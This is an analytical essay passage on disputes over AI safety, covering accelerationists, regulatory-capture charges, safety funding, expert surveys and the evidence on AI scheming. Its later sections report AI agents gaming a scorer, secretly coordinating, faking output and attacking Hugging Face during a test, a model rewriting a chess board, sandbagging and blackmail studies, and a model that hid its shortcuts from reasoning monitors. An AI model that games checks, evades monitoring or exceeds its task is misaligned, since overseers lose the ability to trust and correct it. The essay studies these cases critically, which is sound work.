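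The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" in the first place. Others have argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, or that people would notice the danger and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and break into the systems it needed. They are assuming a great deal, because they define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability alone brings that much power.

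Their reply to Pinker is better. They say people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and then all agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023, and Trump's rejection of a slowdown in 2026 shows that governments have to agree too.

### Shared laws and lost allies

Despite their quarrel, the two communities both want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals, according to Bristow and colleagues. In 2023, AI Now, Gebru and Hanna urged the European Union not to exempt general-purpose AI from its AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the same thing. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that autumn that talk of hypothetical harms diverts legislators' attention, but she later praised Biden's executive order as comprehensive. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research,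 as Yudkowsky does.

AI ethics researchers and safety advocates have treated each other as opponents. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Bryson, a critic from the AI ethics side, called the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI "openly regulatory interference". Bristow and colleagues trace such reactions to resentment among ethics researchers, some of whom had suffered professionally for criticising companies that later adopted the language of safety, and then watched safety advocates gloat over their press coverage. Safety advocates complained that critics dismissed sincere warnings as a fetish or a religion. Officials who oppose regulation have since attacked effective altruism for their own reasons.

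Safety advocates could have benefited from these critics' help. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. These topics are much closer to what the critics know best. The critics, meanwhile, distanced themselves from a movement with money and access to legislators.

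The division also appears in research collaborations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. The separation is not complete, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

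Classifying harms as ethics rather than safety problems can hide faults in safety tools. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers presented their findings as ethics research. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem. An engineer who reads only the safety literature could easily miss the other papers.

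## Investors, companies and officials who oppose safety rules

Many investors, technology executives and American officials want fewer rules for AI companies, while Gebru, Bender and AI Now want more. Some of those who want fewer rules also suspect that companies exploit talk of extinction, but they think the companies use it to encourage regulation rather than to prevent it.

### The case for going faster

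The fullest statement of their case is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, so cheap machine intelligence would bring new medicines, faster economic growth and a patient tutor for every child. In a manifesto that October, he added that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

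Delay can kill people, though "murder" is the wrong word for it. If AI led to a treatment that saved a million people a year, getting it a year late would mean a million more deaths, and nobody would know which deaths the delay had caused. Safety advocates have to count those deaths. They can reply that even a small cut in the chance of extinction might save more lives than were lost to the delay, but nobody knows the size of either effect. The number of deaths also depends on what a rule delays. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine. A pause in training the largest general models might slow medical research, but a requirement to publish a safety plan would hardly affect it.

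The camp's second argument is that safety rules burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that testing and legal advice cost $1 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on these, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.01%. Andreessen's firm, a16z, calls harmful government policies the greatest threat to start-ups. Liability rules are especially risky for developers of open-weight models, because they can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded. If the law held developers responsible for what strangers did with these models, they might stop releasing them. Andreessen therefore wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

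He thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI and spread its use to control populations. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument against a testing agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would queue for approval while China ignored such rules. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That is true, but Sacks was concerned about rules that slow the training of powerful models, and labelling rules don't. Another weakness in his argument is that beating China only helps if the United States can control the AI it builds.

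Andreessen also objected to basing laws on speculation. He asked what hypothesis people who fear AI were testing and what would prove them wrong. He argued that hacking, terrorism and making biological weapons are already crimes, so governments should enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He thought that because AI is only "math and code", stopping its spread would require totalitarian controls.

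This is a good reason to prefer laws against specific harms, since people can check whether such laws work. But criminal penalties don't deter malfunctioning software as they do people, and they usually come after the damage. Andreessen dismissed the idea of such a malfunction by saying that AI isn't alive and so doesn't want anything, but Russell's coffee robot didn't need to be alive to resist being switched off. Andreessen also didn't meet his own standard, because he gave no date or measure for checking his forecast of a historic boom.

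Accelerationists go further than opposing particular rules. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023, helped found effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". The name is a joke about effective altruism. He and his fellow writers argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and markets are such systems, and that people should help them grow. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

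The e/acc movement's argument from thermodynamics can't support its ethical conclusions. Tumours also capture energy and grow, but that is no reason for doctors to help them. Andreessen put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and his manifesto linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, but his own argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He expects AI to remain a tool that people own and control.

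### Regulatory capture

Andreessen used an old economists' story about Prohibition to explain regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules for their own benefit. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it was evil, while bootleggers welcomed the ban because they profited from selling illegal drink. In his version, people who fear extinction are the Baptists, and chief executives who want a government-protected cartel are the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and left them bigger than before.

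LeCun has made the charge since 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture AI regulation. He feared that scare stories would lead governments to regulate open-weight models out of existence and leave a few companies in control of AI. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which released such models.

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on his fears about AI, White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to write laws for the whole country, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

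Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the charge of regulatory capture, because the "Baptists" in Andreessen's argument are sincere too. To prove capture, a critic would need to show that established companies shaped a rule and that the rule hurt their rivals more than it hurt the established companies. If the market then became more concentrated, that would be further evidence, but only if it would have stayed more open without the rule. Andreessen's banking example doesn't meet this standard, since he doesn't show that the banks would have been smaller without Dodd-Frank.

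California's two best-known safety bills offer little support for the charge that safety rules favor large companies over start-ups. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to adapt. SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up would have to become very large before these rules affected it directly. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which supposedly stood to gain, opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53.

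Amodei told his critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The thresholds support his claim. Anthropic could still benefit if a law forced its largest rivals to pay for precautions it already takes, but it would gain much less than it would from a cartel.

LeCun's version does better on this test than Sacks's. Many small companies and universities build on models that a large company gives away, so exempting small developers doesn't help them if the large company stops releasing those models. SB 1047 carried some of this risk because it would have made developers answerable for certain harms caused by modified copies of their models. SB 53 carries less because it mostly requires disclosure.

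Licensing would be easier for established companies to capture. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. A company that already has the staff and money to satisfy an inspector could get a license much more easily than a newcomer. A coordinated slowdown may also preserve the leaders' advantage if it binds everyone, though smaller companies can catch up if it binds only the leaders.

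Opponents of the companies also disagree about what the supposed strategy is. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) says that cigarette companies facing regulation sowed doubt about the evidence, whereas large AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. On this account, the warnings protect the companies from regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His suggestion that the rules would bankrupt AI companies contradicts the claim that they would give Anthropic a monopoly.

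Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison is weak evidence about an industry with only a handful of leading firms. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires. If he is right, a few companies could come to dominate the industry even without regulatory capture.

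### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks also argues that wealthy donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", citing Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who maps organisations concerned with existential risk. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors. These donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed.

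AI safety funding is concentrated. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as by far the largest donor, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation directed $336 million to AI safety research. Total funding is less certain. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt gave two sums from public data, $500 million and $883 million, and said that adding $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

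These sums combine grants for studying how neural networks work with spending on publicity, and institutes' endowments with money already spent. A report by the Bull Moose Project puts the total at $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion more pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That is so much more than Weiss-Blatt's total that it probably includes the same donors' gifts to other causes, such as global health.

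Even $1.5 billion is far less than the $9–15 billion that philanthropists gave to limit climate change in 2023 alone, according to Coefficient Giving. That organization has an interest in making AI safety look underfunded. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion every eight days.

As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides philanthropy. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which includes the same figures, put Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36. It is hard to see how a few mostly American donors could have made Dutch people less positive about AI than Americans.

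The donors' message also differed from most people's worries at the time. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people's concerns are cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, reported that years of extinction warnings had failed to resonate with the public. This complicates Sacks's account, because Weiss-Blatt is his main source on the campaign and thinks it didn't work.

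Warnings can have some effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about existential risk slightly shifted people's ratings. By September 2026, a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But by then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and people inside the AI companies were issuing warnings themselves. These events are a more obvious explanation for recent fears than grants made years earlier.

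The money has probably had more effect on policy. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt credits the movement with influencing Biden's executive order, Britain's AI agenda and the European Union's AI Act. An Open Philanthropy officer makes a compatible claim from the other side of the debate. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he attributes most concrete progress, arguably including government safety institutes and chip export controls, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. People can reasonably object to donors having that much access to government, but that access is not the same as deceiving the public.

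Weiss-Blatt's more serious accusation is that effective altruists attracted recruits by talking about malaria nets and then steered them towards AI. She quotes several of them saying so. In 2015, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that supporters of AI safety should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". The quotations show that some prominent members wanted to play down AI to newcomers, which was misleading. But they do not fit Sacks's story well, because people who wanted to frighten the public about AI would not have advised each other to keep quiet about it.

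### From Paris to "I don't mind guardrails"

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). When a large company requests safety rules, he suggested asking whether they would benefit the public or the company. Vance was arguing about priorities and did not claim that the danger was invented.

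That November the administration turned its attention to state laws. At a meeting in the Oval Office, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told Trump that a patchwork of state laws could make America lose the AI race. Sacks and Krishnan made the same argument, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. Trump soon demanded a single federal standard. Some of his allies disagreed, and his former strategist Steve Bannon called overriding state laws "AI Amnesty".

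The language became much harsher in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. On September 13 Trump still said "We can put guardrails", although he blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

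In the same series of posts, Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. If that is true, AI companies do sometimes need restraining, and a safeguard that depends on one president lasts only while that president is in office.

Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was treating AI safety as one more plot against him, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Days earlier, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Vance was milder, telling reporters he found it a "bit weird" for so many AI companies to beg the government to regulate them (Financial Express, *'Fear plays into China's hands'*, 2026).

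Other officials criticized effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". None of these remarks addressed whether anyone can control advanced AI. The Pentagon had an institutional reason for hostility, because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic and had tried to label the company a security risk.

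In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails". According to the Financial Express article "China has no guardrails", he was also ready to work with Democrats on them, provided regulation didn't put America in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said, falsely, that China has no guardrails.

The change was smaller than it sounded. Trump had accepted guardrails in principle the day before he called the danger a hoax, and he gave no details on either occasion. In November he dropped only the claim that AI needs no guardrail except himself, and he still insisted on staying ahead of China. The timing suggests that he was responding to voters more than to any new evidence about AI, though nobody has shown this.

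### Who stands to gain

Andreessen wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen never applied this test to himself, although he grows richer as AI succeeds. Most prominent people on both sides have something at stake.

| Who | Position on safety rules | Interest |
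|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Against | His firm invests in AI start-ups |
| Guillaume Verdon | Against | Founded Extropic, which designs AI chips |
| David Sacks | Against | Has his own venture capital firm, Craft Ventures |
| Sriram Krishnan | Against | Former partner at Andreessen's firm |
| Jensen Huang | Against state laws; calls the risks overblown | Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies buy |
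| Donald Trump | Mostly against | Bought millions of dollars of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies |
| Anthropic | For some | A reputation for safety may win customers, and rules may burden its rivals |
| Reid Hoffman, an investor who defended Anthropic | Sympathetic | His firm, Greylock, has invested in the company |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn | Fund groups that want rules | Early investors in Anthropic |

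Trump's purchases appear in his 2026 financial disclosures, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic. Safety researchers also have a financial interest, though a smaller one, because their jobs depend on funders continuing to take the danger seriously.

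Interests like these are a reason to check a person's claims, and they are most informative when the person argues against them. Huang has nothing to lose by calling the risks overblown. Amodei's interests are mixed, because rules might help Anthropic against its competitors but a general slowdown would presumably reduce its revenue. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide after he and others called for a slowdown.

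The safety movement's donors have a conflict of interest that Sacks's story leaves out. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged shares to charity. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimates that stock market listings could turn these pledges into well over $100 billion for philanthropy. It presents this money as a threat from effective altruists, but the money would also make the movement's budget depend on the share prices of the companies it wants to restrain. Groups that depend on Anthropic money may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

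Some safety advocates think Anthropic gets too little criticism. Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI, accepts that the company's employees are sincerely worried, but he calls its mission hypocritical. He argues that a company that warns of disaster and keeps building AI makes it acceptable for everyone else to build it.

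## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

Safety advocates often suggest that experts who doubt the danger have never studied the case for it. Sceptics often answer that today's AI systems misbehave only when people set them up badly. Researchers can check both claims without waiting for a superintelligence. There is little evidence on the first claim, but a great deal of new evidence on the second appeared in 2026.

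### Do the doubters know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

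The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that someone can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

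These are clusters of beliefs, and many respondents held some from each. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The paper's abstract understates their familiarity by saying that only 21 percent "had heard of" the term. But 41 percent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a specialised topic within machine learning itself. Some respondents may also have known the idea of instrumental convergence without its name, since 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation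 and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one answer accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other.

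Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey can't show this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who find the subject fanciful. A person's job can also explain both familiarity and concern, because safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work and often chose the work because they were worried. The published percentages imply that only about eight respondents gave their occupation as safety researcher, but their views were so far from everyone else's that they could have produced much of the correlation.

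One part of the survey tested whether arguments change opinions. Field randomly assigned each person to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This doesn't prove that arguments have no effect, because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and few experts would abandon a considered opinion after five minutes' reading.

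The best-known critics know the arguments. LeCun debated them with Russell, and Gallow and Thorstad have analysed them in detail. Even safety specialists disagree about them. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists, all of whom took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Several thought their field relied too much on theory. One of the 17 was Nora Belrose, who co-wrote the attack on counting arguments. McLean didn't choose a representative sample, but the interviews show that people can know the arguments and still disagree with them.

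### The survey behind the "5 percent" headlines

A much larger survey made headlines in January 2024. AI Impacts, a research group, had asked 2,778 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them said 5 percent or more. Many news stories reported this as researchers giving a 5 percent chance of extinction, although the other half had given a lower number.

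Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many questions adopted the "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that the group had received money from effective altruists.

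Dietterich's objection is the most serious because a question's assumptions can change the answer. If someone thinks such machines have a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 5 percent chance of causing extinction if they do, their overall estimate is 2.5 percent. The survey's funding matters less because anyone can read the questions and judge them. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether researchers considered the risk a concern, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction.

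Roughly 14 percent of the about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited took part. The survey is good evidence that concern was common among AI researchers, but it can't establish that 5 percent is the right number. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026, and researchers' expectations can change quickly, as they did after the release of ChatGPT.

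A more informative study would give sceptical experts several weeks of reading, check that they understood it, and ask for their views again months later, while a comparison group studied something else. If the sceptics became much more worried than the comparison group, critics would have to accept that unfamiliarity explains much expert doubt. If the sceptics could state the arguments accurately and still found them unconvincing, safety advocates would have to stop attributing doubt to ignorance.

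### What the chimpanzees can teach AI researchers

In the 1960s and 1970s, several scientists thought they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

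Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI scheming is repeating some of these mistakes. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and accept that AI systems could in principle scheme. They want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

Some critics think too much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

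Other studies lack a useful comparison. Researchers studying "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. One would expect the same result from a model that simply follows instructions. Some scenarios strongly encourage bad behaviour. In one, a model blackmailed an employee, but the researchers had written the story to rule out other ways of reaching the model's goal.

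Summerfield and colleagues also think a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model is told both to finish some maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down, and it wavers, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. Summerfield and colleagues object for a similar reason to words such as "pretending", which one paper used 137 times about a model that can play many roles and may have no real identity to conceal.

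These criticisms are stronger against claims about how often AI systems scheme than against claims about what the systems can do, because a single well-documented case shows that something is possible. A model that deceives people only when told to is still dangerous if somebody tells it to. Summerfield and colleagues also accept some of the results, including the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games against a strong chess program.

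### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident happened without anyone writing a scenario to provoke it. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws on their own. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how an agent with an impossible task then found a way to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

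Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they organised large projects to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built a check for cheating into the scorer.

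LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He was right about the sandboxes. The supposedly isolated agents shared a software store that let them communicate, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that existing safeguards failed.

LeCun was wrong that the agents did what they were asked, at least in any sense that should reassure people. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. If LeCun meant only that they were trying to get a passing score, that is no more reassuring than Russell's example of a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee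 as asked.

The agents' training may have contributed too. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that it had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A better sandbox might have prevented the attack, but it wouldn't have removed behaviour that training had reinforced.

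Anthropic once gave an explanation much like LeCun's. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that position. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company that includes this episode.

The attack was still far from an attempt to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately faked output, but the investigators saw only small, easily noticed trials. One agent refused to join and called the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*.

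Even so, agents with a very narrow goal looked for information, login credentials and shared computing resources because these would help them achieve it. Instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour, though this happened on a small scale and in a test that was already about hacking. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI agreed to its scope, which excluded the safeguards and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators spent six days on site and had to rely heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts. They analysed only agents that had used the message board. A comparison with agents given solvable tasks might have shown how much the impossible tasks contributed.

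### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Google's evidence comes from comparing training runs. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of satisfying the grader without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to this reasoning too.

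According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to such cheating fell by 61 percent during the run, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

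The comparison suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. Training penalized certain sentences and the model wrote fewer of them, which doesn't show that it wanted to hide anything. The result is still worrying, because Google had discouraged the model from revealing its shortcuts without stopping it from taking them, and anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

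Google's comparison is the newer evidence closest to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, but it involved a small run that was not part of any released model.

| Evidence | How often it happened | Comparison | Did the set-up encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging study | Scores fell when researchers told the model to underperform | The same model with ordinary instructions | Yes, directly |
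| Chess study | o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games | A different model, which did so in 8% | Partly; some prompts said normal play could not win |
| Hugging Face attack | About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined | None | Partly; it was a hacking test with some impossible tasks |
| Google's training run | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | A similar run without pressure on the reasoning | Yes, by accident; the penalty discouraged mentioning shortcuts |

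In another reassuring result, the finished version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The model did try to game its grading in rare cases during training.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, however, if the model can tell that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that the new model recognises tests much more often. It also quotes the model's reasoning as it considered cheating: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model decided not to cheat, but this reason doesn't assure us that it would decide the same way if it expected nobody to find out.

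### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, too, has warned that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Yet in its August 2026 risk report, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

METR reviewed that conclusion in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

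METR, a safety organisation, looked closely at a leading company's models and judged the risk low, which sceptics can fairly cite. But the main reason for that judgement will weaken as the models improve. LeCun expects engineers to improve the safeguards along the way, and METR's review suggests that they still have a lot to do.

### What would change minds about misbehaviour

OpenAI could test LeCun's explanation by repeating its experiment with solvable tasks and secure sandboxes, and counting how often agents tried to get out, since a secure sandbox would stop them from succeeding. If the attempts almost disappeared, safety researchers would have to accept that the faulty set-up explained most of the incident, but if agents kept trying, LeCun could no longer put most of the blame on the sandbox.

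METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. If investigators traced the misbehaviour to a few faulty runs and developers then eliminated it, that would support the view that alignment failures are ordinary engineering problems. That view would be much harder to defend if the misbehaviour kept returning in new forms after careful repairs.

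Safety researchers should also become less worried if models cheat less in everyday work as they become more capable. Records of real use would be better evidence of this than tests, because models would be less likely to behave as though they were being evaluated. Outside investigators would need access to those records, and to the models' actions as well as their written reasoning.

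## Safety laws blocked, weakened and passed

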